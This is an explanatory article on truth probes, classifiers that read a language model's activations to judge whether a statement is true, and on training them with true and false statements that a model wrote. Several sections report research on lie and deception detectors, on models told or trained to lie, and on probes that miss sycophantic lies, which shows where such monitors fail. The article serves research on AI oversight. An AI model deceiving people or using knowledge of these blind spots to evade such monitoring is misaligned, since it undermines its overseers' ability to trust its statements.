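# True and false statements written by language models as training data for truth probes

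## What a truth probe is and why models are asked to write its training sentences

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes while processing a sentence and predicts from them whether the sentence is true. If the probe can separate true sentences from false ones using only these numbers, they must carry some information that correlates with truth. Researchers would like to use that information to detect when a chatbot outputs a statement that its internal numbers indicate is false. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built an early and influential probe of this kind in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*.

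A probe learns from examples, usually hundreds or thousands of sentences labeled true or false. Its input is the internal numbers of one language model, called the subject model. Since 2023, researchers have often relied on another language model, the generator, to write the sentences and label them correctly.

### From a sentence to an activation

Azaria and Mitchell's set of scientific facts contains the sentence "The Earth orbits the Sun." The subject model first splits this text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Here they are "The", "Earth", "orbits", "the", "Sun" and the full stop. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, by a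 mechanism called attention, and then runs each token's vector through a small neural network. The vector computed for one token at one layer is an activation. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, work mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. In that model, the six tokens produce 192 activations, and a typical probe uses one of them.

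A truth probe generally uses the activation at the last token of a statement. Information in these models flows only forwards, so the activation at "Earth" is the same whether the text continues with "orbits the Sun" or "orbits the Moon". Only the end of the sentence has received the whole claim. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested which activations mattered to a model's answer. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt ending in "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and then replaced its activations, one position and one layer at a time, with those from a run in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago". Swaps pushed the output from FALSE towards TRUE at the city name, at the end of the statement (its last token and full stop) and at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Marks and Tegmark put their probes at the end of the statement.

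Choosing which layer to probe is harder. Poulis and colleagues could separate simple true and false statements about cities almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards, but they could separate arithmetic statements such as "37 + 15 = 52" only much deeper in the model.

### Two linear probes and how to score them

The two most common probes are linear, meaning that they multiply each number in the activation by a weight and add up the results. A sentence's score is w · (h − μ), where w is the list of weights, h is the sentence's activation, and μ is the mean of all the training activations. The probe classifies the sentence as true if the score is positive. The label y is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one. Researchers use the term "truth direction" because w is a direction in the space of activations.

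Logistic regression turns the score into a probability,

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and searches for the w that makes this sum over the training sentences as small as possible:

−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

A sentence labeled "true" adds about 0.01 to the sum if the probe gives it p = 0.99 and about 4.6 if p = 0.01, so confident mistakes raise the sum the most.

The difference of class means needs no search:

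w = μ(true) − μ(false)

The direction runs from the average false sentence to the average true one. Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 4,096, and true sentences averaged (3, 1) and false ones (1, 2). Then w = (2, −1) and, if there are equally many true and false sentences, μ = (2, 1.5). A new sentence at (2.5, 1) scores 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 1.5, which σ turns into a probability of 0.82.

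Marks and Tegmark explain that the two methods can disagree when the training sentences also vary in another feature whose direction is not at right angles to that of truth. Logistic regression then tilts w to cancel the interference, because this separates the training data better, while the mean difference does not tilt. The tilt helps on new data from the same source, and one can add it to the mean difference by multiplying by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix. But it may hurt if the aim is to find the direction the model relies on. To test this, Marks and Tegmark added each direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the output moved towards TRUE, on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is a full switch. With LLaMA-2-13B and training sentences about cities and their negations, the mean difference reached 0.85 and logistic regression 0.33. On the larger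 70B model the gap was much smaller, and logistic regression did slightly better in the opposite test (true to false).

Both formulas use only the label y, not truth itself, so w will reflect any difference in the activations between the two labels.

Accuracy is the share of sentences that fall on the right side of the probe's cut-off; with equal numbers of true and false sentences, guessing gives 0.5. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence scores above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a probe that ranks every pair backwards gives 0. Results that depend on a cut-off can change with how it is set. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, re-ran an earlier lie-detecting probe that was reported to catch at least 96% of lies at a false-alarm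 rate of 1%. After they corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the cut-off, the figure was 73.2%.

### The fact, the generator's verdict and the subject's belief

The label "true" can mean that the sentence is factually true, that the generator judged it true, or that the subject model believes it. "Belief" here means only an internal tag of true or false that the model uses, along with other information, to work out what to output. Herrmann and Levinstein look for such tags and treat their existence as an open, empirical question.

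The fact, the verdict and the belief presumably agree for the Earth and the Sun, but they can differ for "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found this sentence in Azaria and Mitchell's data, parts of which ChatGPT wrote and people then checked. Physiologists count further senses, such as balance, so the sentence is at best loose. If a generator offers it as a true statement, the verdict is still "true". The subject model's training text probably included both primary-school books and physiology, so the model could represent the sentence either way. If its internal tag is "false", a probe that read the tag perfectly would be marked wrong on this item, and training would push the probe's weights away from the correct reading.

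Researchers usually want the probe to recover what the subject model believes. Marks and Tegmark set out to determine whether a model believes a statement, and *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) uses the term "belief probes", which makes explicit the assumption that probes recover beliefs. But researchers can't look up a model's beliefs, so they label each training statement by whether it is true or by the generator's verdict. As a result, Levinstein and Herrmann write, the probe is "learning to predict the label, not the actual truth-value".

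The usual remedy is to train on sentences so plain that what is true and what the model believes should coincide. Marks and Tegmark used simple, uncontroversial statements that their models very likely understood. For one of their test sets, Cooney and colleagues kept only trivia questions that the subject model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which they took as evidence of belief. This is decent evidence, but a model's output can differ from what a probe reads inside it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures, then probed it on claims those figures would have accepted, such as that light is carried by an aether, which Darwin's contemporaries believed. The model played its parts convincingly, but the training raised the claims' scores by only 0.05 on a scale where the average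 false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

A drawback of keeping to plain sentences is that, on settled facts, truth coincides with many other properties. Levinstein and Herrmann's examples include being commonly believed, being easy to verify online, appearing in textbooks and being accepted by scientists. A probe that detected any of these instead of truth would do just as well on the usual test sets. Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot separate truth from "commonly believed" with their own data.

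### How far a truth direction reaches

Testing a probe on sentences unlike those it was trained on can show what it has learned. Levinstein and Herrmann did this by negating sentences, for example turning "The Earth orbits the Sun" into "The Earth doesn't orbit the Sun". Their probes, trained on other topics, classified 81 to 83% of the original scientific facts correctly but only 37 to 41% of the negated versions, which is worse than chance. Poulis and colleagues later saw the same reversal in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on their negations. The reversal was gone by the middle layers. The early-layer probe may have learned that "Paris" and "France" belong together, which would make "Paris is not in France" look true.

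Researchers in 2026 largely accept that a linear probe can read truth from activations, but they disagree about how general any one direction is. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that truth occupies two dimensions, one of them tied to whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. Poulis and colleagues reply that this two-dimensional structure appears only temporarily, in the middle of the model's processing, and that the direction also changes with the type of task and the wording of the prompt. In medical question answering, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that changing the register leaves the direction largely intact, while negating sentences or changing the corpus does not.

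Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, reconcile these findings by proposing that general and narrow truth directions both exist. Their probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on and transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Their AUROCs fell to about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model drops its own answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them. Probes may also generalize poorly partly because they are linear. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, found that small non-linear probes beat linear ones in five of six transfers to unseen question sets, with modest AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.74. Cooney and colleagues tested several detectors on models deliberately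 trained to lie and concluded that none can yet support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

What a probe learns depends heavily on its training sentences, and their variety seems to matter more than their quantity. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic probe on the popular benchmark TruthfulQA and got 82% accuracy there, but an average of 54% across eight other datasets. Training on more than 40 datasets gave about 70% accuracy on unseen tasks, and an average of ten examples per dataset was enough for high performance.

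### Where the sentences come from

Tables are the most controlled source of training sentences. Marks and Tegmark filled the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" from a geographical database and made negations by inserting "not". The labels are as accurate as the table, and the wording is the same for true and false sentences, but the method covers only facts found in tables, and each template gives only one sentence structure. Human writers can cover any topic and use judgement, but they work slowly and cost money. Existing benchmarks cover many topics and take little work to use, but many of them contain only correct answers. Liu and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo write convincing wrong answers for several datasets, so the true and false items in those sets have different authors, and a probe could exploit that difference. The remaining option is to have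 a model write both the true and the false statements.

A model writes quickly, can vary the form of its sentences, and can cover subjects for which no table exists. Ying and colleagues used Gemini-3-Pro to produce matched true and false claims on subjects including logic and the plots of novels. Sturgeon and colleagues needed, for each of their historical characters, 120 statements that are false today but that the character would have endorsed, and another 120 false statements that the character would have rejected. No database contains such statements, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write them.

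The first drawback of having a model write the statements is that the labels may be less accurate. Labels for statements built from a table come from a record, but a model's labels come from the same process that produces its errors. Ying and colleagues therefore filtered their items by hand, and Sturgeon and colleagues had a second model audit theirs.

The wording of model-written statements can also reveal their labels. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well a classifier can guess labels from the words alone, with no access to any subject model. Its accuracy was 0.46 on the city template, no better than chance, but 0.99 on "x is larger than y", presumably because the statement is more likely to be true when the first number is large. Templates therefore don't guarantee neutral wording. Garg also tested the classifier on conversations in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had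 played users of a given age. It reached 0.98, matching a published probe on activations. When it was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy dropped to 0.88, so part of what it had learned was one generator's style. Those conversations were designed to reveal the user's age, whereas true and false statements need not reveal their labels, so the result is more a warning about model-written data than a measurement of truth datasets.

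The last risk is that the model writing the sentences and the model being probed may not be independent. They have usually been trained on much the same public text, so a misconception in one may well be present in the other, and comparing the two would not reveal it. Some people go further and call the whole procedure circular.

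## How models are prompted to write true and false statements

Researchers can prompt a language model to rewrite each true statement so that it becomes false, or to write separate lists of true and false statements. The choice affects what a probe can pick up besides truth.

### A fact and its opposite

Azaria and Mitchell wanted statements with a clear true or false label, about subjects covered in the training data of the model they were probing. They also needed several topics, so that they could train a probe on some and test it on another. They found no such dataset, so they built one with 6,084 statements. They used tables to generate the statements for five of the six topics (cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies). A true statement combined an item with one of its properties, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". For a false statement, they took the value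 of the same property from another row chosen at random, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". If the two rows had the same value, they drew again.

Azaria and Mitchell used ChatGPT to generate statements for their sixth topic, general science, because it doesn't fit in a table of properties. They asked for "scientific facts that are well known to humans" and then for the opposite of each one. For example, ChatGPT wrote "The sky is often cloudy when it's going to rain" and then "The sky is often clear when it's going to rain". After curating the output by hand, they had 612 statements, a tenth of the dataset. They do not report what kinds of statement they removed.

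Rewriting a true sentence keeps the false one close to it in topic, length and vocabulary. But Azaria and Mitchell did not specify for the generator what counts as an opposite. The contradictory of a sentence is true exactly when the sentence is false. Putting "It is not the case that" in front of a sentence produces its contradictory. Contraries cannot both be true but can both be false, like "The whole sky is cloudy" and "The whole sky is clear" on a day with scattered clouds. Either kind of opposite is false if the original sentence is true.

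Everyday statements that seem like opposites may both be true. The sky could often be cloudy before rain and also often be clear before rain, so ChatGPT's second sentence can't be labeled "false" just because it seems to contradict the first. Someone has to check both sentences against actual weather.

Writing the opposite of a statement can also change more than one part of it. For example, the dataset contains the false statement "Ice sinks in water due to its higher density". The original was presumably that ice floats because of its lower density. If so, ChatGPT changed both the verb and the reason, which kept the sentence coherent. A swap between table rows changes only one value.

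### Four ways to make a claim false

Ying and colleagues used the same two steps but specified both in more detail. Their dataset, FLEED, is named after its five kinds of truth: fictional, logical, empirical, ethical and definitional. For every kind except ethical, they first asked Gemini-3-Pro for 300 to 600 true claims. In the prompt for empirical claims, they gave three examples, including "Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes". They asked for simple, uncontroversial and easily verified claims about basic, widely known facts from varied fields.

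They then gave Gemini its own claims back and asked it to make them false in varied ways. They suggested four:

- adding "not" or "no"
- replacing key terms with their opposites
- changing a quantity or a description
- substituting wrong information

As examples, Ying and colleagues gave three false versions of one claim about what water is made of. False statements in the finished set include that humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes, that Berlin is the capital of France, and that Captain America's real name is Tony Stark (it is Steve Rogers). Another changes "99 < 100" to "99 < 90". After Ying and colleagues filtered the claims by hand, each of the four kinds had about 600 true and 600 false ones.

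Ying and colleagues argue that having Gemini make claims false in four different ways reduces the risk that a probe relies on an irrelevant feature. If Gemini had made every false claim by adding "not", a probe could have scored perfectly by detecting that word. They set no quota for each method, though, so Gemini decided how often to use each one. They acknowledge that claims written by a model may still have subtle biases.

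The methods also differ in whether one wrong label in the first list leads to another. Suppose the generator gives "Humans have five senses" as a true statement, but a physiologist would call it false. Adding "not" produces a true sentence labeled "false", so both labels are wrong. Changing "five" to "three" produces another false sentence, so only the original's label is wrong.

The false claims also vary in how easy they are to spot. A subject model must know the exact number of chromosome pairs to reject the claim that there are 24, but it can reject the claim that a triangle has four sides from the meaning of "triangle".

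For ethical truth, Ying and colleagues adapted 4,000 short examples from ETHICS, an existing human-made dataset. They put the description of an action in the user's turn and used either "This is wrong." or "This is not wrong." as the model's reply, so whether the reply is true depends on the action. For the other four kinds of truth, the user asks the model to state a fact, and the reply is the claim.

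### Two lists from one request

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had GPT-4 and Google's Gemini write true and false statements together. They asked for a set number of statements, in one list under "true" and another under "false". The statements had to be non-political, non-repetitive and roughly the same length, and could not be opinions. The resulting dataset, TruthGen, has about 4,000 statements.

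Fulay and colleagues used the statements to train reward models rather than probes. A reward model scores a chatbot's possible replies, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. The researchers wanted to find out whether a model trained to favour true statements also comes to favour left-leaning political ones, so they kept politics out of the training data. Each training example consisted of the question "Can you tell me a true statement?", a true reply that should get a high score and a false reply that should get a low one. The same statements could train a truth probe, since that requires only statements labelled true or false.

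A model that gets the same request many times tends to repeat itself, so Fulay and colleagues collected several thousand statements in batches and then filtered them to remove duplicates. They converted each statement into an embedding, a vector computed so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. They grouped the vectors into 2,000 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of 2,000 centre points, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. They kept one true and one false statement from each cluster, which should also have given the true and false lists a similar spread of topics.

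For training, they then randomly paired true statements with false ones. In their published sample, "orangutans are great apes" is paired with "the first human walked on the moon in the 1950s", and a sentence about Pythagoras's theorem with the claim that Saturn is the fourth planet from the Sun.

Fulay and colleagues asked the generators to keep the lists equal only in length. They left the subjects of the false statements, and how blatant to make them, to the generators. One false statement in the sample is "chameleons cannot change color". Another is a longer description of the adrenal glands whose main error is placing them at the bottom of the kidneys instead of the top. Two lists written this way can differ in unintended ways, and a false statement can't be traced back to a true one to see what changed.

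The same researchers used matched pairs for their political test set because they wanted to compare two positions on the same issue. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for 50 pairs at a time, each with a left-leaning statement, a right-leaning statement and their shared topic, and told it to keep the two statements as similar as possible in style and length. Repeating the request produced 13,855 pairs.

### What pairing cancels

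The difference-of-means probe shows what a researcher gains from pairs. If the data consist of n pairs, its direction w is the average difference within a pair:

w = (1/n) Σ [ h_i(true) − h_i(false) ]

Here h_i(true) and h_i(false) are the activations for the two sentences in pair i. In a simplified picture, each activation is the sum of a part for the topic, a part for the wording and a part for whether the sentence is true. The two sentences about human chromosomes have the same topic part, so subtracting one activation from the other removes it.

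In separate lists the topic part disappears only if both lists have the same mix of topics. Say that 60 of 100 true statements are about biology and the rest about geography, while for the false statements the numbers are 40 and 60. If b and g are the topic parts for biology and geography, the difference of means contains

(0.6b + 0.4g) − (0.4b + 0.6g) = 0.2(b − g).

The probe will then be slightly biased towards calling any sentence about biology true. Taking one true and one false statement from each cluster, as Fulay and colleagues did, reduces this bias towards zero. They then paired the statements at random, which doesn't affect this kind of probe because the average difference between two lists is the same however their items are paired. The pairing does matter for methods that use each pair separately.

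Pairing reduces the influence of topic, but it cannot cancel the edit that made the sentence false, so the generator's usual edits become the main concern. If the generator usually adds "not", the part of the activation that goes with "not" remains after subtraction, along with the part for truth. Swapping values between table rows avoids this, because over many sentences each value appears in both true and false statements. Opposites written by a model are not guaranteed to have this balance. If the true and false statements are written as separate lists, differences in both topic and wording can be mistaken for truth.

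Researchers also need to keep both sentences of a pair together when they divide the data into training and test sets. The two sentences share most of their words, so splitting them would test the probe on text that closely resembles its training data. Fulay and colleagues put each question from the multiple-choice datasets they used alongside their own entirely in training or entirely in test. Azaria and Mitchell went further and tested each probe on a topic that was not in its training data.

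### One list of facts, several meanings of the label

Although ChatGPT's list of scientific facts is small, several later studies reused it, or the dataset that contains it, as a source of sentences labeled true or false. Bürger and colleagues (2024) combined a curated version of Azaria and Mitchell's statements with others from Marks and Tegmark. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used that collection with negated and compound forms. A negated statement gets the opposite label from the original. A compound joins statements on the same topic with "and" or "or". An "and" sentence is true only if all its parts are, and an "or" sentence is true if at least one part is. One list can therefore produce many labeled sentences without further use of a generator, but a wrong label in the list can make the labels of sentences built from it wrong too.

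Researchers who study lying need statements that the subject model can classify correctly as true or false, since a wrong answer might otherwise be a mistake rather than a lie. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) filtered statements from all six of Azaria and Mitchell's topics, keeping only those that a small model, LLaMA-2-7b-chat, classified correctly with a probability above 0.85. The experiment then instructed LLaMA-2-70b-chat, a much larger model from the same family, to lie or tell the truth. The larger model can very probably classify the remaining statements correctly too.

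In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) took only true statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset and showed each to the subject model twice, as the model's own reply. The user had told the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world in one version, and a dishonest person in the other. The label recorded which instruction came before the statement.

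Zou and colleagues found a direction by subtracting one activation from the other in each pair and then applying principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. This direction distinguished the two instructions in over 90% of new examples. They call what it measures honesty, which means that a model says what it believes, even if the belief is wrong. They distinguish this from truthfulness, which means that a model avoids saying false things.

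Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) used this contrast to build a deception detector. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), who rebuilt the detector in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, describe its training setup as nearly identical to that of Zou and colleagues, with the same source of facts. The main difference is that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the labels, using the activations at every token of the statement except the last five. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), leaving out the final tokens means the probe has to rely on whatever the instruction has changed inside the model. For example, the words "The blue whale is the" don't show whether the next word will be "largest" or "smallest".

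This design removes two risks of using statements written by a model. A false "fact" on ChatGPT's list cannot produce a wrong label, because the label no longer depends on whether the fact is true. The probe also cannot infer the label from a statement's wording, because both classes contain the same statements. However, the probe is no longer a truth probe, because it learns the difference between a model playing an honest person and a model playing a dishonest one. That difference includes every other effect of the two instructions.

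Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, asked Llama-2-13b-chat whether each of the statements from Zou and colleagues was true. He supplied either the correct answer after an instruction to be honest, or the wrong answer after an instruction to be dishonest when that serves the model. Because the instruction and the answer changed together, the average difference between the two cases mixes their effects. Ackerman used this difference to steer the model, where the mixing may not matter, but it would be a poor test of whether a probe detects the instruction or the wrong answer.

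To evaluate the steering, he had ChatGPT write a similar set of statements, such as "Elephants are commonly found in the wild in Europe". The model already did so well on them without steering that there was little room for improvement. This may often happen when someone asks a chatbot for simple facts without specifying the difficulty.

Two more studies relabeled existing statements in other ways. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to judge statements as "True" or "False" under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. They trained probes to predict the answer each instruction called for, so under the deceptive instruction the correct prediction for a true statement was "False". Ying and colleagues took true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell and put an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest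 person before each one. They counted the true statements as lies because a user who gives that instruction expects false ones.

The same sentence, such as "The Earth orbits the Sun", can be a positive example in one study and a negative one in another. Anyone comparing probes trained on "the Azaria and Mitchell facts" therefore needs to know what the label stood for in each study.

### New facts under the same instructions

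To test whether the choice of facts affects these instruction-based probes, Natarajan and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to invent ten categories of factual statement with different logical structures, and to write 100 true and 100 false statements for each. The categories were comparisons, causal chains, conditionals, sequences in time, exact quantities, definitions, negations, multi-step inferences, hedged claims and descriptions of processes. For example, a true conditional could be "If a number is divisible by four, it is even", and a false one could be "If a number is even, it is divisible by four".

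The request specified how many true and false statements to write and left almost everything else to Claude, including the choice of categories. It did not require each false statement to correspond to a true one or match it in length. Some of the categories also don't suit a true-or-false label. A hedged claim such as "Regular exercise may improve sleep" is hard to make clearly false without removing the hedge. Natarajan and colleagues describe no step for checking the labels, but a wrong label would have done no harm for their purpose because they, like Zou and colleagues, trained their probes to tell which instruction the model had received.

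Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of instruction, facts, layer and tokens, and measured how much of the variation in performance each choice explained. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the facts explained 2.5% and the instructions 70.6%. The figures for Llama 3.3 70B were similar, at 4.5% and 71.0%. They went back to Azaria and Mitchell's statements for the rest of their experiments.

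The labels in these experiments never depended on the facts, so the results don't show that one generated dataset is as good as another for training a truth probe. For example, one option Natarajan and colleagues compared was a control with no statement, in which the probe read only the tokens that mark the structure of a chat, and a truth probe could not learn anything from such data.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the instruction pairs that Natarajan and colleagues compared, so the text that mattered most for these probes was still largely written by a model. Twenty-three pairs targeted particular kinds of deception or harmless behaviour such as joking, and 34 phrased the contrast between honesty and dishonesty in different ways.

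### Generated material for testing probes

Researchers also use generators to make test sets, often because no table or benchmark covers what they want to test. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained or prompted models to accept an invented fact, then tested whether a truth probe would score statements of that fact as true. They used two formats. In the first, they took 40 multiple-choice questions about the fact and made a true and a false statement from each by selecting a different answer, so the two statements shared nearly all their text. In the second, they generated 40 conversations consistent with the truth and 40 consistent with the invented fact.

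On the conversations, the probes tended to favour the invented fact even in the base model, which had not been taught that fact. Slocum and colleagues suspect that their probes, which they trained on a different kind of text, work less well on conversations. A freer format is more realistic, but it can make a low score hard to interpret.

Von Klinski and colleagues gave the generator the most independence. They wanted to test whether probes flag falsehoods when a model plays a character who believes them. They chose 15 characters, among them a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and needed about 100 questions for each on which the character's beliefs clash with the facts. People wrote a few questions and a short description of each character to start with. Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in a loop:

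1. It proposed questions with a yes-or-no answer, such as "Was the 1969 Moon landing staged on a film set?"
2. The subject models answered each question twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once in character.
3. A judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, accepted the question if the assistant's answer agreed with the facts and the character's answer clearly contradicted them. It rejected vague or hedged answers.
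4. Claude looked at the failures, suggested new topics and questions, and revised the description of the character where necessary.

The loop stopped when the judge had accepted 100 questions, balanced between "yes" and "no", or after ten rounds in a row without improvement. When Claude revised a description, von Klinski and colleagues let it say who the character was, but not list the beliefs in question or tell the model how to answer. Without that rule, Claude could have made every question succeed by dictating the answer.

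The procedure produced 1,630 questions. The first author then checked by hand that the factual answers were correct and that all three subject models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) had answered as intended. The final set has 1,486 questions and 8,916 responses, with two responses from each model to each question.

Claude wrote the questions, but the subject models wrote the statements that the probes had to classify. Text that a subject model writes itself is called on-policy text. Sturgeon and colleagues, who also studied characters with false beliefs, had instead supplied the false statements in the user's turn. Von Klinski and colleagues object that this leaves open whether the subject model would ever make such statements.

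Zou and colleagues had used a simpler method, asking LLaMA-2-Chat-13B for question-and-answer pairs with varying degrees of truthfulness. They used ten of the pairs to probe three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat, including the 13B model that wrote them. Five pairs were used to find a direction and five to choose the layer. In the 13B model, the ten pairs gave 53% accuracy on TruthfulQA, compared with 50% for a direction based on examples from a standard benchmark.

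When von Klinski and colleagues used on-policy answers, the false ones always followed a description of a character and the true ones always followed the instruction to be a helpful assistant, so a probe could get every label right from the instruction alone. They therefore made a second version in which both answers follow the description of the character. The instruction no longer predicts the label, but the model did not produce the true answer in response to that description.

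Instead of training on any of this material, they trained their own probe on statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, most of them built from templates like those of Marks and Tegmark. They also included yes-or-no questions about the symbols, with an instruction to always give the wrong answer. Facts this simple don't need a language model to write them, because a template supplies the wording and a table supplies the label.

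## Wrong labels, their effect on a probe and how they are caught

A label from a language model isn't backed by a record, as a label from a table is, so someone has to check whether the statement is true. A label error occurs when a statement's intended label, the truth value it was generated to have, differs from its actual truth value.

### How a label comes to be wrong

Sometimes the generator gets the fact wrong, as when ChatGPT gave "Humans have five senses" as a true statement. The mistake can also be in a part of the sentence that nobody meant to test. In the sample that Fulay and colleagues published from TruthGen, one false statement says that the adrenal glands are large and are at the bottom of the kidneys. It is correctly labeled false, but a version that changed only "bottom" to "top" would still be wrong about the glands' size, since each weighs only a few grams.

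An intended falsehood can also turn out to be true, or sometimes true, like ChatGPT's claim that the sky is often clear before rain. People make this mistake too. Fulay and colleagues also used SciQ, a set of science questions from crowd workers, in which one item asks for the purpose of the body's first line of defense. The correct answer is "to keep out pathogens", but one of the answers labeled wrong is "reject foreign bodies", which means much the same thing.

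Other statements are partly opinions. Fulay and colleagues told their generators not to write opinions, but their list of true statements includes "apples are a good source of dietary fiber", which depends on how much fiber counts as good. In the FLEED dataset, Ying and colleagues define ethical truth by what people generally recognize as ethical, so every label in that part of the data depends on a shared judgement.

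Finally, a statement may be vague or out of date. TruthGen lists "the population of the earth is about 6 billion" as false. The label is correct now, but the sentence was true around 2000, and a subject model was probably trained on many pages from that time. FLEED labels "Gravity is not the force that keeps planets in orbit around the Sun" as false, which agrees with school physics. But in general relativity, gravity is the curvature of spacetime, not a force, so a physicist could defend the sentence.

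A generator with broader knowledge will make fewer factual mistakes, but it can still write opinions and vague sentences. Professional test-makers have trouble with these too. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares language models, released a new version of its knowledge test AA-Omniscience with revisions to "ambiguous or erroneous questions".

### How common wrong labels are

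Fulay and colleagues read several hundred TruthGen statements and found that 90 to 95% were objectively true or false. They describe some of the statements as more subjective, and an opinion has no correct label to reverse. The audit therefore suggests an upper limit of about 10% on reversed labels from generators of that period, not a measured rate of 5 to 10%.

Newer models answer more factual questions correctly. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions answered "closed-book" (from memory), rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. On the closed-book part of FACTS, another Google benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 55.8%, according to *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an article from Hacks/Hackers, a network of journalists and technologists.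 These scores date from late 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 probably do better. The share of wrong answers on SimpleQA Verified fell by about two-fifths between the two Gemini models, from 45.5% to 27.9%, and another cut of that size would bring it to about 17%.

The 17% error rate comes from a test that is much harder than writing simple facts, though the same rate would be alarming in a training set. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, the questions came from human workers, and the test's makers selected them for being difficult for GPT-4 and, in part, for several later models. About 60% of them ask for a date, a person or a number.

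A generator also chooses its own subjects, so it can keep to those it can write about accurately. Some models are quite good at recognizing when they can't answer correctly, or are at least very cautious. Given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%. In August 2026 Epoch AI added an instruction describing the test as a guessing game and requesting a single best guess. Among the models it retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%. A request for exactly 300 facts about a narrow subject might have a similar effect, because the generator has to produce something for every line.

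The best recent evidence on how often models get easy questions wrong comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 544 prompts that people find straightforward. The top five models got 96 to 98% right on a single attempt. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved reading an image. If that share also holds for the top five, their other mistakes came to roughly 0.5 to 1% of all attempts. The error rate on text prompts alone must be somewhat higher. Many of the prompts also test skills such as counting, not facts.

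A generator also has to be right hundreds of times in a row. Kelly and colleagues grouped their prompts into families of four similar ones and checked whether a model succeeded consistently. The top five models averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure.

An error rate of around 1% seems a reasonable guess for plain facts written by the strongest generators of 2026. That would be 40 factual errors in a set of 4,000 statements, and opinions and vague statements would add to the problem labels. The error rate for obscure facts is likely to be closer to the rates on the hard tests.

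### Errors that fall at random

Suppose that a share e of the labels is the wrong way round, that chance alone decides which ones, and that the dataset has equal numbers of statements labeled true and false. The list labeled true then contains a share 1 − e of true statements and a share e of false ones. Its average activation is

(1 − e) μ(true) + e μ(false),

where μ(true) and μ(false) are the averages for statements that really are true or false. For the list labeled false, the two averages change places. The difference-of-means probe subtracts one list's average from the other's, which gives

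w = (1 − 2e) [μ(true) − μ(false)].

So the errors shorten w but don't change its direction. In the earlier example with two numbers per activation, w was (2, −1). If e is 7.5%, the middle of the range in the TruthGen audit, w becomes 0.85 × (2, −1) = (1.7, −0.85). The sentence that scored 1.5 now scores 1.275, and the probe's probability that it is true drops from 0.82 to 0.78. Every sentence stays on the same side of the cut-off, because the cut-off depends on the mean of all the activations and not on the labels.

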